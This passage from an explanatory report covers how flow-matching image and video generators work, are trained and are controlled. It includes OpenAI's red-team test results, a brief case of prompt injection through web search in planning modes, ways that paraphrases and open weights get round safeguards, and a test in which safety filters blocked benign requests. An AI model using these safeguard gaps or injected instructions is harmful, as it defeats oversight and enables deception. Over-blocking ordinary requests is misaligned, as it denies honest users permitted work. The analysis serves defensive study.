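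An edited image must both follow the instruction and preserve the source image. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (Floros, Koritska et al., 2026) found that guidance during the early, noisy steps made editors follow instructions less well. Correcting those steps preserved more of the source image without extra computation. Copying a text-to-image model's guidance setting into an editor may therefore make the editor harder to control.

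### How words and patches interact

The velocity for one patch of a picture depends on the prompt and on every other patch. In a multimodal diffusion transformer, the design used in Stable Diffusion 3 and *Mage-Flow*, text tokens and image tokens enter the network as one sequence. Learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, then uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

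Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Text and image tokens have separate matrices because their values follow different patterns, but they share the attention operation.

For the prompt "a red bicycle against a harbour wall", a patch where the frame is forming can draw heavily on the tokens for "red" and "bicycle". It also draws on nearby patches, which helps the two halves of the frame line up. The prompt's tokens draw on the patches too, so the vector for "red" changes from layer to layer according to the picture so far. In the cross-attention design that Holderrieth and Erives describe, patches take information from the prompt, but the prompt's vectors stay the same.

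The network also needs the time *t*, because a nearly random latent needs different changes from a nearly finished one. A small network converts *t* into numbers that scale and shift the tokens inside every layer. After the last layer, the software discards the text tokens and converts each image token into the velocity for its patch.

Overall layout seems to need less computation than fine detail. In Dao and Metaxas's transformer, most layers process 64 large patches, and only the last few process 256 small ones. This cut computation by up to half on 256×256-pixel images, with good results.

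### Three ways to build a generator

Mage-Flow and Qwen-Image use an encoder to process the prompt and a separate diffusion transformer to generate the image. A developer can test or replace either part without retraining the whole system.

Some models instead generate a picture token by token, as a chat model writes text. An autoencoder with a fixed list of possible tokens turns each training picture into a sequence. The transformer learns the probability of each token given the earlier ones, and the software picks tokens one at a time until the picture is complete. Emu3, which *S1-Omni-Image* cites as an example, handles text, images and video this way. A picture of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 predictions in a row, but each can reuse earlier results and so needs far less computation than a diffusion step. A plain version of this method can't revise a bad early token, and restricting tokens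 to a fixed list loses some visual detail.

Hybrids combine the two methods in a unified multimodal model. The language part works token by token, and flow matching produces the picture. Transfusion, an early example, trained one transformer on both tasks. S1-Omni-Image joins two existing models, a vision-language model and Qwen-Image's diffusion transformer. The vision-language model first writes out its reasoning and ends the text with a marker that selects generation or editing. A learned layer then converts the text's vectors from 5,120 numbers each to the 3,584 that the diffusion transformer accepts.

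Training one network to both understand and generate images can make it worse at understanding them. *Let Vision-Language Models Generate Images through Their Representations* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) avoids this by freezing a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model and adding 0.89 billion parameters for generation. The added layers use the frozen model's attention keys and values at several depths. Both parts share one set of visual tokens, and with these tokens the model kept 99.8% of its original performance across 20 tests of understanding. In controlled comparisons, sharing the tokens produced better images than using a separate latent representation with similar reconstruction quality.

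| Design | How the picture forms | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder and diffusion transformer | All patches change together over several steps | Parts are easy to test and replace | The generator has only the encoder's vectors to work from |
| Token by token | One token follows another | One method covers text and pictures | Long sequences; early mistakes remain |
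| Hybrid in a unified model | Language model writes tokens; flow matching draws | Drawing can use the language model's knowledge and reasoning | More parts to align, and training can weaken understanding |

### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI described its GPT-4o image generator in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that it generates an image token by token. It has said much less about its current models. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes OpenAI's data sources and safeguards but not the model's architecture, parameter count or number of steps. The launch announcement says that images arrive up to 50% sooner than with the previous version but does not explain how. Distillation, a smaller network or faster hardware could each account for the speedup.

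Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes a diffusion-based model trained with a flow-matching loss. The model has between 10 and 50 billion parameters and accepts up to 32,000 tokens of text. The card leaves out the number of steps, the guidance setting and any preference training.

An outside tester of a closed generator therefore can't tell which part of the system produced or prevented a bad picture. If the provider replaces the model with a distilled version, or adds a hidden step that rewrites prompts, earlier test results may no longer apply.

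### Training on preferences and rewards

Flow matching teaches a model to imitate its training pictures, including the ugly and badly captioned ones. Post-training then teaches the model to produce pictures that people or automated judges rate highly. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of pictures in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new pictures, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce pictures like the high-scoring ones.

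Reinforcement learning normally works by making successful random choices more frequent. Flow sampling makes no random choices after the initial noise, so this approach needs some adaptation. One method, Flow-GRPO, adds randomness to the sampling steps. Diffusion-NFT, which Microsoft used for *Mage-Flow*, leaves the sampler alone. It adds noise to the generated pictures and trains on them with a modified loss:

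*L* = *r*‖*v*⁺ − *v*‖² + (1 − *r*)‖*v*⁻ − *v*‖²

The score *r* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how a picture compares with others for the same prompt. The target *v* is the usual flow-matching velocity. The prediction *v*⁺ lies in the direction the model is changing, and the prediction *v*⁻ lies in the opposite direction. Training therefore moves the model towards producing pictures like those with high scores and away from those with low scores.

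Mage-Flow's text-to-image training used about 20,000 prompts. For 10,000 of them, a text-recognition model compared the lettering in the picture with the requested words. For the rest, a vision-language model scored the pictures, 4,000 prompts for appearance and 6,000 for details such as counts and positions. Training took only 200 updates. The team used all three kinds of prompt throughout because training on lettering alone could have damaged the model's other abilities.

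None of these three scores measured whether the model should have drawn the picture. The editing version's scores covered instruction following, preservation of the source, plausibility and lettering, but not consent or harm. A builder could add a penalty for forbidden content, but its effect would depend on how well the judge recognised that content. Without such a penalty, training a model to follow prompts better may also make it better at following harmful ones.

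### Planning before drawing

Some products now run a language model before they generate an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason about a request, search the web and produce several images from one prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* puts the limit at eight images and notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons and searches first. Searching helps with requests such as a poster of tomorrow's weather, which needs facts that no training image contains.

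Planning also gives the provider a chance to change a harmful request. OpenAI tested its ordinary and thinking modes with prompts designed to obtain forbidden images. Before it blocked any outputs, 22.0% of the images from the ordinary mode broke its rules, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training that turns hostile requests into safe ones. After its checks, about 0.9% of all images from the ordinary mode and 0.8% from thinking mode broke the rules and escaped detection. The checks caught 96.1% of the ordinary mode's violations but only 87.5% of thinking mode's, possibly because the violations that remain after planning are harder to recognise.

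A web search also brings in text that the user did not write and may never see. If a page contains instructions, the planner could pass them to the generator, which is the same injection problem that lettering in an image causes for image editors. The plan and the search results therefore need checking as well as the prompt.

A safety classifier can check a written plan. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes a method that trains a small LoRA so that the text encoder has the effect of a prompt rewriter. This removes the separate rewriting step, but the added details exist only as vectors, which a text classifier cannot inspect.

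### What this means for control

The prompt adjusts the velocity in every layer at every step, and the picture results from all those adjustments and the starting noise. The generator has no stored list of subjects that an operator could edit, and no single step contains the forbidden item. In the one-number example, *x* is 0.305 halfway through the run, which is neither black nor white, but the result is already determined.

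Blocking a word therefore has a limited effect, because a paraphrase can produce similar vectors and velocities, and so a similar picture. An operator can also steer the model away from unwanted content by replacing the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of that content. This makes the content less likely but does not rule it out, and anyone running open weights can turn the steering off. Concept removal, which alters the weights to stop a model from drawing a chosen subject, has to change a process spread across the network.

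A provider could check the picture before it is finished. At any step, *x* + (1 − *t*)*v* gives the current estimate of the final latent, which the autoencoder can decode. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) reports that even the first estimate shows the overall layout, the main colours and the placement of objects. A check might therefore recognise two figures embracing early enough to save some computation. It would be much less reliable for a face or a person's apparent age, because early estimates average over many possible pictures. A four-step model also has few points at which to check.

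The starting noise also makes testing harder, because the same prompt can give an acceptable picture with one set of random numbers and a forbidden picture with another. If a prompt produces a forbidden picture once in 20 attempts, a tester who generates a single picture has a 95% chance of missing it. The tester would need 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

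## Generating video and sound

A video generator learns by flow matching, like an image generator, but its latent also extends through time and is often paired with a second latent for sound. The added time dimension means that generation takes far more computation. Video can also fail in new ways, because a face has to stay the same from frame to frame and a voice has to match the lips.

### Compressing frames

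Video autoencoders can compress across time because neighbouring frames in a clip are nearly identical. A common design encodes the first frame alone and then combines each later group of four frames into one latent frame. A clip of 121 frames, about five seconds at 24 frames a second, becomes 1 + 120/4 = 31 latent frames.

Suppose the frames measure 1280 by 720 pixels and the autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold. Each latent frame then has 160 by 90 positions, and patches of 2 by 2 reduce these to 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens. The whole clip has

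31 × 3,600 = 111,600 tokens

An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 4,096 tokens, so the clip has about 27 times as many. Full attention therefore takes about 740 times as much computation for the clip, while the layers that process each token separately take only about 27 times as much.

HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent with 8.3 billion parameters, compresses more heavily. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes an autoencoder that shrinks each side sixteenfold and time fourfold, and stores 32 channels. This reduces the clip's 334.5 million pixel values to about 3.6 million latent values, or one for every 94, whereas Qwen-Image's autoencoder stores one for every 12 in a still image. Each latent frame covers a sixth of a second, so a quick movement such as the lips closing on a "p" may have to fit inside one.

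Accurate reconstruction may not be the right goal, either. *V-RAE* (2026) argues that latents tuned to reproduce pixels are poorly organised by meaning, so it builds its latents from a frozen vision model instead.

### Making it affordable

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens. HunyuanVideo 1.5 groups neighbouring tokens into blocks, averages each block and uses the averages to estimate which blocks matter to each other. It combines this selection with a window of nearby blocks and computes attention only for the pairs that remain. Tencent measured the time for one generation step at 720p on eight Nvidia H800 processors:

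| Frames | Latent frames | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 31 | 2.01 s | 1.56 s |
| 241 | 61 | 5.51 s | 2.95 s |

Doubling the clip's length multiplied the generation time by 2.7 with full attention and by 1.9 with sparse attention. With other software optimisations, a ten-second clip took 97 seconds with full attention and 58 with sparse. For a five-second clip the difference was only two seconds, so sparse attention matters mainly for long clips.

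Most builders also avoid generating at full resolution. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times the pixels of a 720p frame, so full attention would take about five times as much computation. HunyuanVideo 1.5 therefore produces five to ten seconds at 480p to 720p, and a second diffusion transformer upscales the result to 1080p. SkyReels-V4, a model from the Chinese company Skywork AI, generates every frame at low resolution and a few keyframes at high resolution. A refiner then sharpens the remaining frames and adds new ones in between. *SkyReels-V4* (2026) reports 15-second clips at 1080p and 32 frames a second with this method, and sparse attention in the refiner reduces the computation for attention about threefold.

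The upscaler is also a generator and can change what the first stage produced. Tencent compared animating a picture directly at 720p with animating it at 480p and then upscaling to 720p. The upscaled video had more stable shapes (70.1 against 66.7 on the company's scale) but looked less like the source picture (68.8 against 72.1). A check on the low-resolution version would therefore miss anything the upscaler adds.

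Distillation cuts the number of steps, as it does for still images. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) aim for two steps in *DUET*, whereas HunyuanVideo 1.5's timings are based on 50. They write that student models trained to copy the teacher's paths produce more varied videos, while those trained to match the overall distribution of its results produce better-looking ones. DUET assigns different noise levels to different experts to get some of both benefits.

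These savings matter for security because they let people generate video on home computers. HunyuanVideo 1.5 can make a five-second 720p clip using 13.6 GB of graphics memory if idle parts of the model are moved out of that memory, so it can run on a single gaming card.

### Whole clips and chunks

A generator that makes the whole clip at once starts with noise in every latent frame and refines all the frames together. Each frame can draw on later frames as well as earlier ones, which helps keep people and rooms consistent. But the user has to fix the length in advance, and the computation needed rises steeply with length. A minute of 720p video would have about 1.3 million tokens, and full attention would take around 136 times as much computation as for a five-second clip.

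According to *Vorch-Director* (2026), a single pass with full attention can't produce a minute of video, so models generate long videos in successive chunks. Each chunk starts from noise but depends on the chunks before it. Working in chunks allows streaming, in which viewers watch the first chunk while the model is still making the next. *EditStream* (2026) uses streaming for interactive generation and editing.

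The weakness of this method is drift. In training, the earlier footage is usually real and clean. In use, it is the model's own output, which *AlayaWorld* (2026) points out already contains errors. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose each chunk adds an error *e* and passes on a multiple *a* of the error it received:

*E*ₙ = *aE*ₙ₋₁ + *e*

If *e* = 1 and a one-minute video has twelve chunks, the final error is 7.2 when *a* = 0.9, 12 when *a* = 1 and 21.4 when *a* = 1.1. The error levels off only if *a* is below 1. Real drift is less regular, but most remedies try to make the model correct inherited errors instead of amplifying them.

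*Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) distinguishes the gradual loss of picture quality from attribute drift, in which the model loses track of earlier content. *ABot-World-0* (2026) reports that when a video runs longer than those used in training, people may change identity and movement may slow or freeze. Clearing the stored history removes the accumulated errors, but also the record of who and what was in the scene. *Goodbye Drift* (2026) describes the result as a sudden jump, sometimes to a different object.

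One remedy is to train the model on histories that contain its own mistakes. *Cycle-World* (2026) also trains a model to predict backwards, which pushes the generator towards sequences that can run in reverse. It reports better consistency over 60 seconds. *Goodbye Drift* attributes drift to the lack of future frames constraining each chunk, and replaces the one-way chain with steps constrained on both sides.

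### Starting from pictures and footage

SkyReels-V4 handles several kinds of visual input with one mechanism. It stacks two things on the noisy latent: the encoded frames that the user supplied, with black where there are none, and a mask that marks which parts to keep. Changing the mask changes the task:

| Task | What the mask marks as given |
|---|---|
| Video from a prompt alone | Nothing |
| Animate a picture | The first frame |
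| Connect two pictures | The first and last frames |
| Continue a clip | The opening frames |
| Edit a clip | Every region that should stay the same |

HunyuanVideo 1.5 also stacks the first frame on the latent. Like Qwen's image editor, it encodes that frame a second time, using an image-recognition model, and adds the resulting features to the token sequence.

When a user supplies a photograph as a reference for a person, they want the same person in the video, but not necessarily the same pose, clothes or room. SkyReels-V4 places the encoded photograph before the clip in the token sequence and gives it a negative time position, which marks it as context instead of a frame to show. It also passes the photograph and the prompt through a multimodal language model, so the prompt can refer to a particular picture.

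References add proportionally less computation here than in an image editor. One frame-sized reference adds 3,600 tokens to 111,600, which increases the computation for attention by about 7%, and nine would increase it by about two-thirds. In an image editor, a single full-size reference quadruples it. This probably helps explain why video generators can accept so many references.

Seedance 2.0 can follow a storyboard, which is usually text that describes the shots in order, or plan the shots itself from a short prompt. SkyReels-V4 uses a separate model to rewrite the user's prompt in a fixed format, with tags for dialogue, singing, sound effects, music and on-screen text.

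A model that follows one input closely may follow another less well. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on the model, includes a test in which users supply a first frame and a separate clip whose movement the model should copy. Kling 3 Omni, a rival from the Chinese company Kuaishou, scored 4.31 out of 5 for preserving the first frame and 1.97 for copying the movement. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71 and 2.64. Kling tended to keep the first frame almost unchanged but produce weaker motion.

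### Generating sound with the picture

Older systems made a silent clip and added sound afterwards, or made the sound first and animated a face to match. Joint generators start with random noise for both the video and the sound and refine them together, so the timing of the words and the movement of the lips can influence each other.

Ovi, an open model with 11 billion parameters, uses two transformers of identical design, one for video and one for audio. Low, Wang and Katyal (2025), in *OVI*, took the video transformer from an existing model and trained the audio transformer from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, mostly speech. They then connected the two in all 30 blocks, so that video and audio tokens attend to each other in every block.

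In Ovi, five seconds of video become 31 latent frames, but five seconds of sound become 157 tokens. Without a correction, audio token 30 would have the same time position as the last video frame, although it belongs about one second into the clip. Ovi multiplies the audio positions by 31/157, or about 0.197, so that the middle of the audio lines up with the middle of the video. Low and colleagues found that even a small amount of badly synchronised training footage impaired lip movements, so they filtered the footage strictly for synchronisation.

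SkyReels-V4 has the same kind of paired design. Its masks apply only to the picture, so when a user edits a clip, the audio half generates a completely new soundtrack. DreamX-Creator, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, processes picture and sound separately in the first half of the network and connects them in the second.

The alternative is a single transformer for everything. Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Apollo*, describe a 26-billion-parameter model from Kuaishou, also known as Klear. It joins the tokens for video, sound and their two captions in one sequence and applies full attention to all of them. By masking some of the tokens, the same model can also learn from silent video or from sound alone. Wang and colleagues compared this design with a paired one:

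| Measure | Paired transformers | Single transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 0.675 | 0.028 |
| Timing mismatch (lower is better) | 1.163 | 0.650 |
| Lip-sync confidence | 3.76 | 6.79 |
| Consistency of identity | 0.62 | 0.80 |

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of the single design. The audio half of the paired model started from random weights, and its word error rate of 0.675 suggests that it had barely learned to generate intelligible speech. Ovi, another paired model, scored 0.035 elsewhere in the same paper. Wang and colleagues also tried a pretrained audio half, which learned faster but still gave worse results than they wanted. Apollo also beat Ovi on lip-sync confidence, by 6.79 to 4.28, but it has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on different data. A single transformer may well synchronise better, but these results don't establish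 that.

It is also hard to tell how much the sound and picture halves coordinate. If a prompt mentions a barking dog, each can follow the prompt separately, so they can appear to match without coordinating. *Beyond Co-Generation* (2026) investigates whether the apparent alignment in current models comes from any exchange between them.

### Seedance 2.0 and what ByteDance leaves out

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. The model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, with two-channel sound. A request can combine text with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The model can copy a person, a movement, a visual style or a special effect, and it can edit or extend uploaded footage. Google's Veo 3.1 could extend only clips it had generated.

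In ByteDance's own tests, Seedance 2.0 was well ahead of its rivals. Expert evaluators rated its motion 3.75 out of 5 for clips made from a prompt alone, against 3.10 for the runner-up, Kling 3.0. It also led a public ranking based on blind votes in April 2026, 79 points ahead of Veo 3.1. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that lead corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons.

The report gives much less detail about how the model works. It describes the architecture only as unified, efficient and large-scale, and gives no parameter count, number of steps or account of the training data. ByteDance had disclosed slightly more about the previous version in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), which identifies a multimodal diffusion transformer as the basis of the design. The company mentions a "structured safety assessment framework" but publishes no attack success rates or other results.

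ByteDance also ran a study in which evaluators tried to tell Seedance 2.0's clips from real footage. The report says that ByteDance used the findings to tune the model's visual style, but it omits the result, which would be useful to anyone judging the risk of deception.

### Where current models still fail

Commercial models generate at most 30 seconds of video per request, and the one-minute results come from research systems. Users can join clips together, but a face or a room may change at each join.

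Consistency gets worse as the number of references grows. *MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 requests, each with several references. Some models treated different views of one person as different people. Others swapped people's identities, pasted a reference picture into the scene almost unchanged, or produced speech while the lips stayed still. Body structure was a common weakness, and even the best system, Seedance 2.0, scored only 3.95 out of 5 for it. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave most of the scores, though the resulting rankings agreed closely with human preferences.

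In this test, safety filters blocked 18 of the 300 requests to Seedance 2.0 and 55 of the 300 to Google's Gemini Omni, although the team was testing ordinary quality and had built the requests mainly from royalty-free material. A filter that blocks 18% of such requests considerably hinders honest users. Zhang and colleagues also noticed occasional damage to real people's faces in Seedance 2.0's clips, which they suspect comes from stricter safety processing.

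Physics is the weakest area. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, gave six models 600 prompts, each as text alone and with a first frame. Where possible, they used specialised vision models to track the objects in each clip and then compared measurements such as speed, size and momentum with physical laws. The table shows three of the models working from text alone:

| Score out of 100 | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.2 |
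|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 92.2 | 88.0 | 73.1 |
| Picture quality and smoothness | 68.4 | 55.4 | 68.1 |
| Motion and persistence of objects | 55.6 | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| Geometry and space | 52.2 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
| Materials, light and heat | 47.2 | 30.8 | 18.1 |
| Mechanics and conservation laws | 30.0 | 25.3 | 20.5 |

Chen and colleagues set the thresholds for each measurement by hand, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of the clips were correct. The gap between the first row and the last is still large, and supplying a first frame hardly changed it for Seedance 2.5 (96.8 against 29.0). However, *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent models, such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, as markedly more capable than those in an earlier physics test.

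These weaknesses offer limited protection against deception. Collisions, liquids and crowds are difficult to generate, but a video of a person talking to a camera involves little physics. The embrace between two strangers from two photographs is harder, since their bodies have to touch without merging. Yet when Seedance 2.0 animated a picture, interactions between subjects of the same type were among its best results, scoring 3.64 out of 5 for motion and 3.91 for following the prompt.

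### What motion and voice add to an impersonation

A fake photograph can place someone in a room, but viewers still have to infer what the person did there. A fake video can show the whole act, from the approach to the reaction. With sound, it can also make the person appear to say exact words in a particular tone. The picture and sound make each other more convincing, because a familiar voice makes the face more believable and matching lip movements make the words seem to come from the person.

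Copying a person's appearance and voice from separate references is still difficult. ByteDance's evaluators rated how closely Seedance 2.0's clips matched a person supplied by the user, giving it 3.18 out of 5 with reference images, 3.35 with a reference video, and 2.37 with an image and a voice recording together. Kling 3 Omni, the only other model in the comparison that accepted an image and a voice together, scored 2.05. The models can more easily produce a convincing speaker when they don't have to imitate a particular person. Without that requirement, Seedance 2.0's English speech scored 4.17 for both sound quality and synchronisation.

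These ratings measure resemblance to the reference, not the chance of fooling a colleague or a relative. Someone watching a short, compressed clip on a phone may accept a weaker likeness than an expert who has the original recording. The sound can also come from outside the video model. The *SkyReels-V3 Technique Report* (2026) describes audio-driven avatars, which animate a face to fit an existing recording, so the voice quality depends on the recording rather than the video model.

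Editing real footage removes much of the remaining difficulty of making a convincing fake, because the room, the clothes and most of the gestures can be real while the mouth movements and soundtrack are generated. A viewer who recognises the real event has a reason to trust the false words, which helps explain why Google restricted speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash.

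## Choosing and cleaning the training data

The pictures and clips a builder chooses for training determine much of what a generator can produce. An operator can replace a safety classifier in a day, but removing something the model has already learned requires changing its weights. The choice of data also determines whose photographs the model might leak, who has grounds to sue, and which outsiders could tamper with the model.

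### Gathering pairs

Text-to-image training needs pictures with matching text, and the web supplies both. Many pages include alt text, a short description for people who can't see the image. LAION-5B, an open data set that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022, has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, with a link to each image instead of the image file. LAION ran CLIP on each English pair and kept it only if the vectors for the image and the text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.28.

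Alt text is often just a file name or a product code, so builders now use vision-language models to write new captions. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker et al., 2023) reports that OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. Recaptioning also affects safety, because the model has less chance to connect a man's name with his face if the new caption says "a man at a podium" where the old one named him.

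The next step is deduplication, or removing duplicate pictures. Comparing every pair in a set of a billion pictures would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes grouping similar pictures into clusters and comparing only within each cluster, which takes fewer comparisons. In a test on part of the data, one clustering found 85% of duplicate pairs, and five different clusterings together found 97%. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the data set.

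Classifiers then remove sexual, violent or poor-quality pictures. This filtering can have side effects. OpenAI's filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, probably because the sexual pictures they removed showed women more often than men. OpenAI compensated by giving more weight to some of the remaining pictures.

For video, software also cuts long footage wherever the shot changes, drops clips with little motion, and captions the rest. For Stable Video Diffusion in 2023, Stability AI started with about 580 million clips and kept 152 million.

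### What developers disclose

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) describes the training data in unusual detail. Bing's crawler collected pictures from February 2024 to May 2026, skipping paywalled pages, sites that had opted out, and sites on a US government list of piracy markets. Microsoft also bought data, and its staff rendered scenes such as billboards to improve the model's spelling. The company did not train on customers' prompts or uploads.

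Microsoft's summary still has some gaps. Microsoft names GPT-4o as a captioning model but attributes only about 1,000 captions to it, in a set of more than a billion pictures. The summary's answer on illegal material is one sentence about following the law and best practice. The AI Accountability Lab's *MAI Image 2* assessed the summary for an earlier Microsoft model and gave it grades of C+ and D+.

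Other developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the underlying chat model's card for information about training data. Getty Images, by contrast, uses only pictures that it or its partners own or license, and each year it shares revenue with the contributors whose work went into training.

| Developer | Source of the pictures | Stated size | Stated treatment of harmful training data |
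|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Web crawl, Wikipedia, licensed and private collections, rendered scenes | More than 1 billion images | Safety classifiers; a general statement on illegal content |
| OpenAI | Public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers | None | Classifiers against explicit material, including sexual content involving minors |
| Google DeepMind | Refers to another card | None | "Dataset filtering", without details |
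| Getty Images | Its own library and 18 named partners | None | Licensed sources; releases from people shown |

None of the four gives an error rate for its filters, so a buyer can't estimate how much harmful material got through.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel had searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material without viewing the pictures. The search began with entries that LAION's classifier had rated as probably unsafe, and software compared the linked pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, many of which child-protection organisations confirmed.

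That is about one entry in 1.8 million, but it is a minimum because fingerprints identify only known images, many links had stopped working, and Thiel did not check the whole set. Anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures had probably downloaded illegal ones.

LAION withdrew the data set within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The cleaned version did not change models already trained on the old set. Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off the model-sharing site Hugging Face the same month, but people who had copies could keep using them.

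In April 2024 several large developers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI, committed to principles from the child-safety organisation Thorn. The principles called on developers to remove illegal images from training data and to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content.

### Separately learned concepts

The second measure is necessary because a generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training data. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, and the same ability lets it combine children with sexual content. Thiel acknowledged that this ability might matter more than the illegal images in the training data.

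In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on simple shapes that varied in size, colour and form, leaving out some combinations. The models learned to draw the missing combinations, and their success depended on the product of their skill at each attribute. With three attributes, for example, a model that gets each right 50% of the time gets all three right about 12.5% of the time, while one that gets each right 95% of the time gets all three right about 86% of the time. A model can therefore seem unable to draw a forbidden combination early in training and draw it easily later, without any new example of it.

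A builder can try to prevent a model from generating sexual images of children by removing either nudity or children from the training data. Stability AI filtered nudity strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, then loosened the filter for version 2.1 after users complained about how the model drew people. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, using children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for the forbidden images. Existing detectors could not find every child in a data set. When even a small percentage of the pictures of children remained, testers needed only a few more attempts to generate a child wearing glasses than with an unfiltered model. Further training on pictures of children restored the concept even after perfect filtering. Cretu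 and colleagues concluded that such filtering gives hosted generators limited protection and open-weight ones none.

Licensed training data does not rule out offensive outputs either. Getty Images warns that its model may produce offensive pictures of people by combining features it learned separately, so the company also blocks some prompts and outputs.

Filtering is still worth doing because it keeps illegal files off the builder's computers, avoids further use of images of real victims, and can make bad results rarer. But it doesn't prove that a model can't produce them.

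### Why memorisation happens

The flow-matching mathematics explains why a model might reproduce its training pictures. The ideal velocity points towards *m*, the average of all the latents that could have produced the current mixture *x*. If the only possible latents are the training examples *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, then

*m* = Σ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *tz*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *t*)²)

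The weights add up to 1. As *t* approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and almost all the weight goes to one training latent. A network that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore produce only training pictures.

Duplicate pictures and unique captions make this worse. A picture that appears *k* times gets *k* times the weight. If only one picture has a given caption, that picture is the best estimate for the caption from the first step, so the network only has to learn which picture goes with which caption.

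In practice a network cannot memorise most of a large data set. The first Stable Diffusion models had about 890 million parameters and learned from at least 160 million pictures, so they had fewer than six parameters per picture. Models therefore copy only a small share of their training pictures, and testers have to search for the ones they copy.

### Extracting training pictures

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues searched for memorised training pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose the 350,000 training pictures with the most duplicates and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different results, so a group of nearly identical images suggested memorisation. They compared these groups with the training pictures. An automatic test confirmed 94 copies, and manual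 inspection raised the total to 109.

This is only 0.03% of the captions they tried, even though they chose the captions most likely to work. But 58% of the extracted pictures were photographs of a recognisable person, and a low average rate doesn't help the people whose photographs were copied. Most of the extracted pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but duplication wasn't essential. The team also extracted three of the 500 most unusual training pictures from Google's Imagen, each of which had appeared only once.

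A second experiment used small models trained on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard research set. The team extracted 1,280 of these pictures, or about 2.6%. After they removed duplicates and trained again, the number fell by 23%, to 986. The remaining extraction came from the small data set and long training.

### Data size, training time and video

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023) that, with enough training data, diffusion models can learn general patterns of faces instead of storing examples. They trained pairs of networks on sets of faces that did not overlap. With few pictures, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same new face when given the same noise.

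*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) studied how training time affects memorisation. Models began to produce good pictures after roughly the same amount of training whatever the size of the data set. They began to memorise their training pictures later, after an amount of training that grew in proportion to the number of those pictures. Stopping in the interval between these two points gives good pictures with little copying, and a larger data set makes the interval longer.

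This rule describes the data set as a whole, so it is less reassuring for a duplicated picture. If a picture appears 100 times in the data, the model trains on it 1,000 times in ten passes, compared with ten times for a picture that appears once. Small fine-tuning sets carry a similar risk, since a LoRA may be trained on a few dozen portraits for hundreds of passes.

Video models can memorise both appearance and movement. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024), by Chen, Liu and colleagues, measures the two separately, because a clip may copy someone's gestures while changing their clothes and the room. A check for matching frames alone would miss that copying. The researchers extracted training videos from every open text-to-video model they attacked. They also found that video models could reproduce still pictures from their image training, which deduplicating only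 the video data would miss.

### Defences against copying

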